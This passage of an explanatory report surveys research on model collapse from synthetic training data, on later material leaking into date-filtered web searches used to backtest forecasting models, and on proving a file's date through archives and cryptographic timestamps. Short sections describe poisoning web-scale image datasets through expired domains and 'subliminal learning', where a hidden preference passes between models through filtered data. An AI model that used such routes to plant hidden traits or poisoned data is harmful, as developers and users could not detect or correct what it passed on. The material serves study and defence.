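Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested the idea on language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters. They trained the models from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories totalling 470 million tokens. Each model then wrote a new training set of the same size, which either replaced the previous data or was added to it. When the new stories replaced the old data, every type of model became worse at predicting the original stories, and after eight rounds the largest model was inventing words such as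 "possibilitant". When the data accumulated, the models stayed as good or improved.

Having more data explained only part of the difference. When the team replaced the stories with a growing amount of synthetic text, the models still got worse, though more slowly. They also declined faster when the synthetic text was generated with less randomness, which supports the suspicion that beam search sped up the decline in the *Nature* experiment.

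Results for other kinds of data were more mixed. A model that generates molecular structures stayed roughly stable over eight rounds when new data was added to the old. An image model trained on celebrities' faces still got worse, though far more slowly than when new data replaced the old, and it stopped producing details such as glasses. Keeping old data may therefore protect average performance without preserving rare features.

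### When a little synthetic data sets a limit

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a gloomier conclusion by assuming that synthetic data is always wrong in the same way. They also used linear regression, but with a fixed share p of synthetic examples mixed into the real ones. When there is plenty of data,

error ≈ σ²d/n + p²c²

where n is the total number of examples and c² measures how far the rule behind the synthetic data is from the real one. More data shrinks the first term but not the second. In the one-number example, if a share p of the data is too high by c, the average of all the data is too high by p × c, and squaring that gives p²c².

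According to the paper's abstract, a synthetic share of 1% can be enough for collapse. Collapse here means that the error eventually stops falling as examples are added, but the harm may be tiny. With 100 variables and σ² and c² both equal to 1, a 1% share sets an error floor of 0.0001. At 10,000 examples, the ordinary error is 0.01, a hundred times larger, so the floor is too small to notice. The two become equal only at a million examples. With a 10% share, the floor is 0.01, which already equals the ordinary error at 10,000 examples.

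Giving synthetic examples less weight removes the floor only if their weight falls towards zero. Dohmatob and colleagues also find that synthetic data can harm larger models more, because they fit the synthetic pattern more closely. In one test of language models with 12 to 24 layers, trained only on synthetic stories, the larger models did better with fewer than 10 billion training tokens and worse with more than 30 billion.

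Their test of mixed data used a language model with 124 million parameters and another collection of children's stories. As the synthetic share rose, the model improved more slowly with extra training data. The team expected the improvement to stop eventually but did not show this. The evidence that improvement stops is therefore strong in the simplified mathematics and in small networks that recognize handwritten digits, but weaker for language models.

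Gerstgrasser's and Dohmatob's teams disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. When everyone keeps the old data, the error levels off at 1.64v, whereas it would have fallen to about v/100 if all 100 batches had been real. In both theories, extra synthetic data doesn't reduce the error. Gerstgrasser's team says that keeping the old data avoids collapse because the error stays bounded, while Dohmatob's team calls a similar levelling-off "strong model collapse".

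The underlying disagreement is about how models make mistakes. Language models err in consistent ways, such as overusing "delve", and these errors don't average out as random noise would, so Dohmatob's assumption is more realistic in that respect. But successive models err in different ways, and developers try to correct them, so the same error is unlikely to persist forever.

Both theories also treat any difference from the original data as an error. That makes sense if the aim is to predict how people write, but for answering questions correctly, a clear explanation by a good model may be better training data than the average web page.

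*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) tested the deliberate use of synthetic text in one generation of large-scale pretraining. Mixing natural text with web text rephrased by a model did not necessarily hurt, and most of the benefits of synthetic data came from this kind. Textbook-style text written by a model often made the results worse, even when mixed with a large proportion of natural text. One plausible reason is that a rephrased page keeps the facts and variety of the original, while a textbook written from scratch contains only what the model already tends to produce. These results provide little evidence about what happens after ten generations, but they contradict the idea that any synthetic text harms a large model.

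### Eight definitions of collapse

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions of the term. Three define collapse as a rise in the model's error on real data, whether any rise at all, a catastrophic rise, or a rise without limit. Four define it as a change in the model's output, which may lose nearly all its variety, merge or drop whole categories, lose rare cases, or start to include things that the original data would never contain. The eighth defines it as a change in how quickly extra data improves the model.

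The table applies three of the definitions to the linear models above.

| Definition of collapse | Replace all data | Keep old data and add new | Mix in a fixed share of biased data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error grows without limit | Yes | No | No |
| Error is higher than with the same amount of real data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Extra data stops reducing the error | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Researchers have read the same chart in opposite ways. In one experiment that Schaeffer and colleagues discuss, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues counted it as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising.

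The *Nature* experiment can also be read both ways. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that in an earlier version of the paper, perplexity rose, then fell and settled 12.5% to 50% above the first model's level, so it didn't grow without limit. But later generations of the model wrote text that the original would never have produced, which is collapse under another of the eight definitions.

Even in the normal-curve example, the average error grows without limit because the mean drifts, which has little to do with lost variety. With the corrected variance, which divides by n − 1, the expected squared drift of the mean grows by 1/n of the original variance each round. After 100 rounds with n = 100, it equals the original variance. If the model divides by n instead, the shrinking variance slows the drift, and the expected squared drift never exceeds the original variance. This small change in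 the formula determines whether the model "collapses" under a definition based on unlimited error growth, although nearly every run loses its rare cases either way.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that developers can easily avoid the most alarming scenarios, since these usually require deleting all the old data after each round, but they consider the loss of rare cases a real threat. Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo also worked on *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, so they aren't neutral judges. Their point about definitions is still easy to check, and it explains more of the disagreement than any single experiment.

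A developer who still has the original data or an earlier model can recover from model collapse by going back and training again. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, repeat the common view that collapse is irreversible, but this is true only when the developer has lost access to both. For recovery, a few well-kept archives are more useful than a web free of AI writing.

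### Models that learn from each other

On the web, many models learn from one another's output. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent this as a network, with an arrow from each model to any model that learns from it. They say a model collapses when its error grows without bound relative to that of a model trained on the same amount of real data.

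Some sources in the network never change, including real data and any model that nobody updates. Wu and colleagues prove, for linear regression and a broad class of other statistical methods, that collapse starts in groups of models that learn from none of these sources, even indirectly. These groups drift without limit, and any model that learns from them, directly or through others, collapses too.

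Suppose three models learn only from one another, while a fourth gets 90% of its data from people and 10% from one of the three. The three models' error grows without limit, and roughly 1% of their squared error (10% squared) passes to the fourth, so its error also grows without limit even though most of its data is human. But a model can learn entirely from synthetic data without collapsing if the model generating that data learns only from stable sources.

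The theory is fairly reassuring for the largest developers, because their web crawls include human writing and their models are unlikely to be cut off from it completely. Small specialized fields are at greater risk. For example, if hospitals could share only artificial patient records and kept generating new records from old ones, the original patients' data could lose all influence without anyone noticing. The result describes what happens after infinitely many rounds, and it does not establish in general how soon the damage becomes serious.

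### Synthetic text first, human text last

Li and Zou (2026), in *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, show that training on all the synthetic examples before the real ones can remove the error floor that Dohmatob and colleagues found. They studied stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of training a model in small steps. When real and synthetic examples arrive in random order, the synthetic ones keep skewing the model, and the same p²c² floor appears. With the synthetic examples first, the error falls to zero as the amount of data grows.

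The second stage works because training on real data gradually reduces the effect of the model's starting point. If each real example moved the model 10% of the way towards the right answer, only about 0.5% of the original error would remain after 50 examples. The synthetic stage can still help by giving the model a better start. Li and Zou prove that it helps exactly when it leaves less error after the real stage than the ordinary starting point would. Good synthetic data is therefore most useful when there is too little real data to correct a poor start.

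Li and Zou tested this only in linear regression. In the second stage, a language model may forget useful things along with the habits it learned from synthetic text. Their method also requires the developer to know which examples are real, and for web text, a trustworthy early date is one of the few easy ways to tell.

### Checking synthetic data before using it

Another approach is to use synthetic data only after something outside the model has checked it. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, using five open models of 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters. They started with human-made questions and verified answers. In each round, the current model wrote new questions about skills it was bad at, and the team kept those on which its answers varied moderately. GPT-5 mini, a stronger model from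 OpenAI, then checked and standardized the answers. The team trained the next model from the same starting point on all the data so far.

After five rounds, the models' average scores across four reasoning tests were 0.7 to 1.0 percentage points higher than those of models tuned on the human data alone. A simpler method, Self-Instruct, added questions without targeting weaknesses. It kept the human data and used the same answer checks, but its models scored 0.5 to 0.9 points lower than those trained on human data alone. Keeping the human data and checking the answers prevented a severe decline, but wasn't enough to make the extra synthetic questions helpful.

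When the team extended its own method to nine rounds on one model, scores rose in every round, by smaller and smaller amounts. The experiment shows that checked synthetic data can improve on a fixed set of human data, and that the choice of questions matters as well as the accuracy of the answers. It doesn't show that a model can keep improving on its own output, because part of the gain may have come from GPT-5 mini's knowledge, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge.

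Overall scores can also hide losses in a model's weakest subjects. In an earlier test with ordinary synthetic data, Llama 3 got better at arithmetic questions about money and data, which were already among its stronger subjects, but worse at algebra and scheduling, where it was already weak.

A developer who can't check every text could at least try to measure how much of a corpus is synthetic. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) scores a whole corpus by its vocabulary, its share of rare phrases, and how much the predictability of its texts varies across three small language models. It compares the results with a reference sample from before AI writing became common, so the method needs reliably dated text.

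The tests were too small to show that the tool would work on a web crawl. In the main test, the team built 36 small corpora by mixing eight ordinary sentences with six repetitive templates. The combined score ranked the corpora well by their share of synthetic text, with a correlation of 0.93, but counting vocabulary alone did slightly better, at 0.97. Fluent AI text would be harder to detect than these templates.

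The team also tested whether removing suspicious text helped. They trained a small model on eight invented facts in a corpus that was 70% synthetic, then removed the highest-scoring parts first. The model had learned nearly all the facts even from the full corpus, so it had almost no room to improve. Once the team removed 75% of the corpus, they began to delete the facts too, and the model remembered fewer of them. Myakala and colleagues therefore have no evidence yet that their filter improves a model. A filter that is too strict can also discard the rare human text that a developer wants to protect.

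### What does dated human text add?

The anchor text that prevents collapse can be new or written by AI. In both *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* and *Strong Model Collapse*, the "real" stories were AI-written. They worked as an anchor because they stayed the same while the models changed. Newly written human text would also work, but an early date lets people identify suitable text without an AI detector.

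Automatic checks reduce the need for such an anchor in mathematics and programming, but in other subjects they can't restore lost variety. Suppose models stop using a regional idiom. A checker can select the best of the texts they produce, but if none contains the idiom, selection can't bring it back. Someone has to supply writing by people who use it.

Some properties of synthetic text are also hard to filter out because they aren't visible in the text. Xie and Hu describe experiments on "subliminal learning" in which a model that preferred owls generated data unrelated to owls. Even after the researchers filtered the data, a second model trained on it acquired the same preference. This happened only when both models came from the same original model. A sufficiently early date rules out this kind of influence.

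Dated human text is probably most valuable for testing models, which takes far less text than training them. A developer can set aside a few thousand old documents, never train on them, and measure how well each new model predicts them. Rare words, minority dialects and unusual subjects need separate scores, since the average can stay level while a model gets worse at these. But a model may do worse on writing from 2021 only because it has learned how people write in 2026, so the developer also needs some recent writing that is known to be human.

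## How does later material get into data with an early date?

An early date is useful only if everything in the dataset is at least that old. Later material often gets in without anyone intending to deceive. The owner of a web page from 2017 may keep editing it for years without changing the date at the top, so a program that downloads the page today gets the current text with a 2017 date.

The best measurements of this problem come from research on forecasting. Researchers who backtest a forecasting model often let it search the web with the search engine's date filter set to the day the question opened. Leaks are fairly easy to recognize in these tests, because a page dated 2021 that reports an event from 2023 must contain later material.

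### What a date filter lets through

El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo. They took 393 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers became known between 2021 and 2025. A language model wrote 10 to 20 searches for each question, and the researchers collected about 100 pages per question that passed the filter. Of the 38,879 pages from Google, 33.2% contained information from after the filter's cutoff date. DuckDuckGo returned 34,454 pages for 389 of the questions, and 34.5% of those pages contained later information.

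Another model, gpt-oss-120b, graded each page by how much its later information would help someone answer the question. The table gives the share of questions with at least one page at or above each grade.

| Later information on the page | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| On the topic, but no help | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| A weak clue | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| A major clue | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| The answer itself | 41.0% | 54.8% |

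These percentages depend on the worst of about 100 pages per question, so rare grading errors could inflate them. If the model wrongly graded one page in 200 as containing the answer, about 39% of the questions would seem to have such a page even if none did. Two people graded 134 pages, and the model's grades matched theirs on 76% after the researchers merged the two lowest grades. That sample is too small to rule out an error rate of one in 200. The finding that a third of all pages contained later information is less sensitive to such errors.

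El Lahib and colleagues also measured how much the leaks helped a model forecast. They had the model answer 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, after its training cutoff, with different sets of Google results. They graded the forecasts by Brier score, the average squared error. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

| Pages the model received | Average number | Brier score |
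|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.244 |
| Clean pages | 73.5 | 0.242 |
| Pages with a major clue or the answer | 4.8 | 0.108 |
| Pages with the answer | 2.6 | 0.129 |

Five leaking pages helped the model far more than 74 clean ones. Leaks would probably help less in an ordinary backtest, because the researchers picked these 93 questions for having a page that revealed the answer, and they gave the model the leaking pages without the clean ones. The grading model also knew the correct answers, so it may have given high grades to some old pages that only suggested the right answer.

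Leaks were more common for questions with older cutoff dates. On Google, about 46% of the pages for questions from 2021 and 2022 contained information from after the cutoff, compared with 34.5% for 2023 and 26.6% for 2025, the year before the paper came out. This is probably because pages found for older questions have had more time to change.

### How an old page gets new content

The most obvious way is through later edits. For a November 2021 question about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, Google returned a database of missile launches that first appeared in 2017. Its owners had kept it up to date, so it listed launches through 2023. AI-written paragraphs can get into old pages in the same way.

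A webpage's sidebar can introduce later information even if nobody edits the article. For the same question, Google returned a 2016 article whose main text contained no later information, but a box of related articles beside it mentioned a missile launch in December 2023.

A page's own date may also be wrong. Another question, from November 2021, was whether a new country would join NATO before 2024. Google returned a page tracking candidates in the 2020 US election. The page was marked as last updated in 2020, but its text included the fact that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. Checking the search results against the dates on the pages would have missed this leak.

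Finally, a later page can reveal the answer by what it omits. For a question from October 2021 about whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, Google returned a CNN timeline of the conflict from 1951 to 2025. The timeline mentioned no war, so a reader could infer that none had started. The page's address contains "2025/06", so the page apparently dates from more than three years after the question, and a simple check of the address would have caught it.

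Databases of figures change too. Paleka and colleagues give the example of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal. Enron drastically restated several years of earnings, and many databases no longer contain the original numbers. A trading strategy backtested on those databases would use figures that investors didn't have at the time. Governments also revise economic statistics, so careful question writers specify which release they mean. For example, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, ask whether the first estimate of British growth for the second quarter of 2026 will exceed the 0.6% first published for the quarter before.

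### Old pages in today's order

A search can reveal later events even if every page it returns is old and unaltered. Google ranks pages from 2018 with today's software, which reflects what people have found important since. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and restricted the results to before December 2018, pages about the Wuhan Institute of Virology ranked high, although the institute became internationally famous only during the pandemic. A search for "jan 6" restricted to before 2020 returned an article on how the Electoral College works, although few people connected that date with US politics until the attack on the Capitol in 2021.

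These examples suggest this explanation but don't prove it, because nobody can rerun Google's 2018 ranking to compare. If it is right, removing pages with later text doesn't help, since the clue is in the choice of pages. Paleka and colleagues suggest ranking pages by simple word counts or with an older language model. Either method would keep out later knowledge, but the pages it found would probably be less relevant.

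### Reposts and reused addresses

Old text often reappears under a new date. For example, one newspaper may reprint another's article a week later. This is mainly a problem for people who build tests, as with the 2025 AIME problems that closely match older ones.

News archives contain a lot of repetition. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) started with 26.5 million news articles from Common Crawl. They removed 5.6 million because another article had the same title within seven days, and 1.1 million more because their text was nearly identical to another article's. The removed articles made up about a quarter of the collection, though two articles with the same title aren't always copies.

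Ye and colleagues kept the article with the earliest publication date in each group of duplicates. That is the right choice if the dates are correct, because the earliest date shows when the text first appeared. But if three copies are correctly dated to March and a fourth is wrongly dated to January, the rule keeps the fourth. Anyone who removes duplicates this way should check copies dated much earlier than the rest.

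New material can also appear at an old web address. Many image datasets contain captions and web addresses but not the images, because storing the images would be expensive and could raise copyright and privacy problems. Each user downloads the images from the original sites, perhaps years after the list was compiled. Two researchers using the same 2021 dataset may therefore have different images, and some of the newer ones could be AI-generated.

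In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) measured how much such collections change. They compared the original files of Conceptual Captions, a 2018 set of 3.3 million captioned images, with what the same addresses returned in 2023. An image still came back from 2.9 million addresses, but only 1.1 million of the files were identical to the originals. In LAION-400M, released in November 2021, about 183 million of the 408 million images had changed by August 2022.

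Many changes are harmless, as when a site resizes a picture or saves it in another format. Carlini and colleagues examined a few thousand LAION sites and found none that appeared to have changed its images maliciously. But one web domain in Conceptual Captions had passed to a new owner, who replaced every image with an advertisement. The captions in the list still described the original pictures.

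The list's maintainers can prevent such substitutions by publishing a cryptographic hash of each original file, so that users can discard any download with a different hash. This takes maintainers little effort, and six of the collections in the study now do it. But a hash changes even when a picture is only resized, and strict checking would discard 62% of the Conceptual Captions images that are still online. "Perceptual" hashes tolerate small changes, so they can't guarantee that an image is the original.

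### Snapshots

The safest remedy is to store copies of the pages at the time. *Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) did this for several hundred forecasting questions, with tens of thousands of pages for each. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) expanded the benchmark to 1,417 questions and 15 million documents, and the third edition has 2,386 questions. Because the stored pages don't change, researchers can give a new model the same material as an old one.

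FutureSearch, the company behind the benchmark, built a search tool that imitates Google. It sends the model's query to a live search service, discards every page it has no stored copy of, and writes new summaries from the stored text. This keeps later text out, but the results still follow today's ranking. Wang and colleagues avoid that problem by ranking pages using only word statistics from their own archive, which holds about 20.1 million news pages captured before July 2026.

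A snapshot contains only what someone thought to collect. The second edition of *Bench to the Future* relied on pages gathered while each question was still open, so its makers had to plan ahead. Wang and colleagues instead use news pages that Common Crawl collects continuously, so they can write new questions for any past date the archive covers. *FutureSim* (2026) similarly uses 7.36 million news articles, releasing them to the model day by day and blocking access to the live web. News archives cover material outside the news less well, such as company documents or specialist forums.

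Even a snapshot needs the right date for each page. Suppose a newspaper publishes an article on 1 March, updates it on 20 March, and a crawler saves it on 21 March. If the archive files the copy under 1 March, a model forecasting on 10 March can read the update. If the archive files it under 21 March, the update doesn't leak, but the model can't read an article that people could have read on 10 March. Wang and colleagues use the capture date. Ye and colleagues use publication dates for 58.6% of their 18.8 million articles, modification dates for 28.3%, and capture dates for the rest. They also used a language model to check the top search results for each event for leaks. The capture date is better for keeping out later material because it doesn't depend on the publisher's metadata.

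A snapshot also cannot remove what a model learned in training. In the newest edition of *Bench to the Future*, the questions date from late April and May 2026, and one model, Claude Opus 5, has training data that runs to May. FutureSearch found no sign that the model had learned the outcomes, but could not rule out that learning more about that spring's news had helped the model search.

### Revision histories and filters

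A revision history can be more precise than a snapshot. Wikipedia's includes the time of each edit, so Wang and colleagues could take the last version of an article from before their cutoff, even if no crawler had visited the page at the time. But few other websites publish their full history.

For the rest of the live web, researchers have to filter pages by content. *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) first restricts a search by date and then has a language model read every result. The model removes a result if it mentions anything dated after the cutoff, including scheduled events and predictions, or if the timing is unclear. The model isn't given the forecasting question or the answer, which is sensible because a filter given the answer may remove legitimate evidence for it. Wang and colleagues describe another system whose filter withheld a forecast of award nominations because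 it matched the outcome, although the forecast had appeared two days before the announcement.

To measure the filter's effect, Ma and colleagues gave four models the same 300 questions, scored from 0 to 100, where random guessing would earn about 34. The models scored 41 to 45 without search results, 56 to 61 with filtered results, and 72 to 73 with results restricted only by date. Removing the filter added 13 to 16 points, more than the 11-point gap between the best and worst of the 27 model configurations in the main test, so a ranking of forecasting models could easily reflect how well each team screened its search results.

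Leakage probably doesn't explain all of those points. The filter kept only 40% to 43% of the results, and some of what it removed was legitimate, such as schedules. It also made mistakes, such as removing a page from September 2025 for being later than a cutoff in April 2026. Even so, this experiment is closer to an ordinary backtest than El Lahib and colleagues' comparison, because the models received clean and leaking results together.

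A stronger model checked a random sample of 10,000 results that had passed the filter and still found later facts in 137 (1.37%). People confirmed all 137 leaks and found none in 1,000 of the results the model had judged clean. With a sample of 1,000, the model could still have missed leaks in up to about 0.3% of the results, so the true rate could be as high as 1.7%.

A rate of 1.37% may seem negligible, but a forecasting agent reads many results. If leaks are independent,

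chance of at least one leak in n results = 1 − (1 − 0.0137)^n

In Ma and colleagues' tests, a model could receive at most 20 results per attempt, of which about eight would pass the filter. The chance that at least one of those eight contains a leak is about 10%. The chance rises to 50% if 50 results pass the filter, and to 94% if 200 do. To keep it below 5% for 50 results, no more than about one in 1,000 of the results that pass the filter could contain a leak.

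Leaks are probably not independent. If one page reveals an outcome, other pages about the same event may too, so the leaks will be concentrated in fewer questions. Many leaked facts will also be irrelevant to the question. The formula therefore overstates how often a leak spoils a forecast, but it shows why the share of pages with leaks is a poor measure of how many questions are affected.

A filter also can't correct a wrong date in the question itself. One of Ma and colleagues' questions asked for the top three drivers in the 2026 Monaco Grand Prix. Its recorded resolution date was 8 June, so the search allowed pages up to 7 June, including a report of the result published that day. One version of GPT-5.3 Codex found the report and answered correctly in all three attempts. Another version of the same model answered without searching and was wrong every time.

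Filtering can make a test too easy even when it removes all the later material. Paleka and colleagues point out that an article may have been misleading before its author updated it. A forecaster at the time would have read the misleading version, and a snapshot from then would preserve it, but a filter removes the article, so the model is tested without it.

Snapshots and revision histories should therefore come first, with filtered pages used only to fill gaps. Wang and colleagues combine all three. About half the results in each search come from the archive, and a language model screens the rest. In tests that used only the live web, the model withheld 16.0% of 302,561 pages. The team had 3,087 pages reviewed again with more computation and found that 14 (0.5%) had wrongly passed.

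### What to record

Many of these failures come from using a single date for several different things. Whoever builds a dataset should store at least four facts about each item, as in this made-up record for the missile database:

| Record | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed publication date | 2017 | A clue to when the first version appeared |
| Capture time | 11 November 2021, 09:00 UTC | The latest possible date of the saved text |
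| Source version | Revision 412 | Finding the same text again |
| Hash | Fingerprint of the saved file | Checking that a copy is unchanged |

Each item in a dataset should have its own capture time, because large collections take time to build. Wikipedia's English dump takes nearly a day to produce, so it can include an evening edit to one article but miss a morning edit to another. COYO-700M, an image collection released in August 2022, took almost a year to gather.

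*OracleProto* first appeared in May 2026, but the current text at the same address quotes prices from 6 October and includes questions that were still open in May. Someone who cites it only as a paper from May, without giving the version, could imply that its later results existed then.

The builder should hash the file exactly as it arrived, and again after any cleaning. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a difference between two copies comes from the website or from the cleaning software. Scanned books need separate dates for the printing and the transcription, since either step can introduce modern text.

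A capture time can't show that a test question is new, so test builders should also record the earliest copy of the question they could find elsewhere and how they searched for it. These records help people catch honest mistakes, though a dishonest builder could invent them.

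## How can a date be proved to someone who suspects a forgery?

To convince a sceptic, the evidence for a date has to come from somewhere that the file's owner can't alter.

The date on a file can't prove its age to someone who suspects a forgery. A computer dates a new file from its own clock, which the user can change, and free programs can rewrite the date of an existing file. Blogging software usually lets authors choose a post's publication date. Git, the program most developers use to record changes to code, accepts any date the developer enters. It computes an identifier for each change from the content, the date and the previous identifier, so altering an old date changes every later identifier. People who already have a copy of the history can therefore detect the alteration, but anyone can write a whole new history today and date it 2019.

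### A forged drive from 2007

Craig Wright, an Australian computer scientist, claimed to be Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified inventor of the digital currency Bitcoin. An industry group sued him in London. In the High Court's *COPA v Wright Identity Issue Judgment Appendix* (2024), the judge upheld all of the group's forgery allegations.

One of them concerned a copy of a computer drive. Wright said it dated from 31 October 2007, a year before Bitcoin's inventor published the design, and that he had not edited it since. Experts for both sides agreed that somebody had edited it between 17 and 19 September 2023, and the judge found that Wright was responsible. During part of the editing, the computer's clock was set to 31 October 2007, so the new files took on that date.

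The forgery failed because Windows records more than the dates a user normally sees. The original computer ran Windows XP, which did not keep a certain kind of log, but the copy contained such logs, with entries from 17 September 2023. More than 165,000 of the user's files, over 99%, had the original account's identification number, but 71 had a different one, including every new document that supported Wright's claim. The group's expert also recovered a deleted earlier version of the drive, in which one document contained the phrase "the original Bitcoin White Paper" where the later version had "the proposed Timecoin system".

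Other documents failed for simpler reasons. Wright's supposed minutes of a 2007 meeting were on paper from a notepad that the manufacturer first shipped in 2012. An accounting database logged entries in the order the user added them, which exposed the backdated ones.

The case is only mildly reassuring, because a drive with 165,000 files gives a forger many chances to make a mistake. After the expert's first report, Wright produced new documents, all but one in formats with little or no internal metadata. A plain text file has no internal log, so finding no trace of forgery in one is very weak evidence that its date is true.

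### What a web archive adds

A web archive saves a copy of a page and labels it with the time on the archive's own clock, which the page's owner doesn't control. The largest is the Wayback Machine, run by the non-profit Internet Archive. Wright also presented an encryption key with a false early date, which the Wayback Machine helped to expose. Peter Todd, a Bitcoin developer, notes that the key doesn't match the one in the archive's January 2011 copy of bitcoin.org.

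However, the page a visitor sees may differ from the one the archive saved. A browser assembles a page from many files, and some of these may be missing from the archive or load from the live web. Lerner, Kohno and Roesner showed in *Rewriting History* (2017) that the current owner of a web domain could sometimes supply new content for an archived page that had once used that domain. They bought an abandoned domain that had been part of the Reuters site, changed how a 2011 copy of the Reuters home page looked to every visitor, and then undid the change.

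In a thesis version of this work, Lerner reports that 74% of the archived copies examined from the 500 most popular websites had a weakness that could let someone fully control what visitors saw. Copies from 37 domains cited in a set of 991 legal documents also had such a weakness. These figures overstate the practical danger, because usually only the owner of one particular domain could exploit each weakness, and Lerner knew of no malicious case. The Wayback Machine has since blocked many of these attacks and now shows visitors when it saved each part of a page.

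A site's owner can also prepare a page so that they can change its archived appearance later. *The Power to Never Be Wrong* (Kirchner, Tsoukaladelis and colleagues, 2025) found that this was possible in seven of the eight archives tested. Owners could also show the archive a different page from the one ordinary readers saw. TU Braunschweig's *Memories at risk* (2025) explains that the stored copy itself doesn't change, so an expert with access to the stored files could discover the trick.

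Archive.today, which removes all working code from the pages it saves, was the archive that resisted later changes by outsiders. That protection doesn't stop a dishonest operator, and in early 2026 Wikipedia's editors found evidence that the site's own operator had altered archived pages to discredit a blogger, according to Heise's *Hundreds of thousands of links*. Tom's Hardware's *Wikipedia officially blacklists all links to Archive Today* (2026) says that the altered copies were of a blog post involved in the dispute. Wikipedia had about 695,000 links to Archive.today. The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's newspaper, dates the decision to drop the site to 20 February.

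For most pages, a Wayback Machine copy is still good evidence of a date, since few people have both a motive and the means to tamper with it. If a lot depends on the page, it makes sense to check the stored files and look for copies in other archives. Some libraries protect their collections similarly, by holding separate copies and regularly comparing them, so a forger would have to alter many copies at once.

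### Why archived pages don't give a stable hash

Comparing an archived page's hash with an earlier one is not a reliable way to detect tampering. In *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web*, Aturban, Klein and colleagues downloaded 16,627 pages from 17 archives 39 times each over 442 days. For each download, they computed one hash for the page and all its images and other parts. An unchanged page should have given the same hash every time, but 88.45% of the pages gave at least two different hashes, and 16% gave a new one on every download.

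Most of the causes they describe are innocent. Some pages contain a program that picks an image at random. Archives rewrite links, and the same link may lead to a 2008 copy of a picture one month and a 2009 copy the next. If a picture is missing, viewing the page can prompt the Internet Archive to fetch the picture from the live web, which changes the page for the next visitor. One archive used a service that disguised email addresses differently on each download.

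Public hashes of the pages that visitors see would therefore raise constant false alarms. The stored files are much more stable, but archives rarely let outsiders download them. Nelson, Weigle and colleagues (2018), in *Blockchain Can Not Be Used To Verify Replayed Archived Web Pages*, make the same objection to storing hashes of displayed pages in Bitcoin's ledger. A useful hash has to be computed from the file as the archive first saved it.

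In 2018 the television host Joy-Ann Reid said that someone had fabricated old posts on her blog or in archived copies of it. The Internet Archive denied that anyone had hacked its copies. Aturban and colleagues point out that an independent record would have strengthened the Archive's case.

### How a cryptographic timestamp works

A cryptographic timestamp can show that a file existed by a given date. A good hash changes whenever the file does, and nobody can feasibly construct a file to match a hash that someone else has already published. If a newspaper printed a file's hash on 1 March 2020, the file must have existed by then. The hash doesn't reveal the contents, so this works for private files too.

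In 1991, Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta worked out how to prove the dates of many documents. *Improvements to time bracketed authentication* describes their method as a chain or tree of hashes that connects each document to one published hash, which could appear in a paid newspaper advertisement, for instance. In a chain, each record includes the hash of the one before. To insert a backdated record, a forger would have to change every later record, including those that other people already hold.

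A tree allows one published hash to cover any number of files. For four files with hashes a, b, c and d, the published hash, called the root, is

root = H(H(a, b), H(c, d))

where H(x, y) means the hash of x and y joined together. The owner of the third file keeps d and H(a, b) as proof. To check it, anyone can compute c from the file, combine it with d, combine the result with H(a, b), and see whether this gives the published root.

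Doubling the number of files adds only one hash to each proof, so

hashes in a proof = log₂(number of files), rounded up

For 750 million files, the proof needs 30 hashes, because 2²⁹ is only about 537 million and 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion. With SHA-256, a common hash function, each hash is 32 bytes, so the whole proof is 960 bytes, less than a page of text.

The root still needs a trustworthy date. A timestamping service that follows the internet standard RFC 3161 adds the current time to a hash and signs both with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature, but they have to trust the service to keep its clock accurate and its key secret.

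Anchoring a root in Bitcoin avoids relying on one organisation. Bitcoin's public ledger grows by one block of transactions about every ten minutes. Each block includes the previous block's hash and takes an enormous amount of computation to produce, so changing an old block would mean repeating that work for every later one. OpenTimestamps, the project behind *A timestamping proof standard*, runs free servers that put hashes into the ledger. *Archive Assisted Archival Fixity Verification Framework* (2019) describes a similar service that combines all the hashes it receives each day into one.

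| Method | Source of the date | Precision | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper notice | The printed date | A day | Someone who could replace every library's copy |
| Signed timestamp | The service's clock | Seconds | The service, or a thief with its key |
| Bitcoin | The time in the block | Hours | Someone who could outcompute the whole network |

Starling Lab recommends a good signing service unless a project needs to avoid trusting anyone. It suggests that archivists use both methods, with several signing services. Using both is sensible because a proof takes up only a few kilobytes and the methods are unlikely to fail together.

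### One timestamp for 750 million files

In 2017 Todd and other OpenTimestamps developers timestamped about 750 million files in the Internet Archive, including books, films, music and software. They didn't have to download the files, because the Archive publishes a hash of each one. They collected the hashes with a program of about 60 lines, combined them into a tree, and put the tree's root in a single Bitcoin transaction. Todd suggests that separate transactions would have cost about $116 million.

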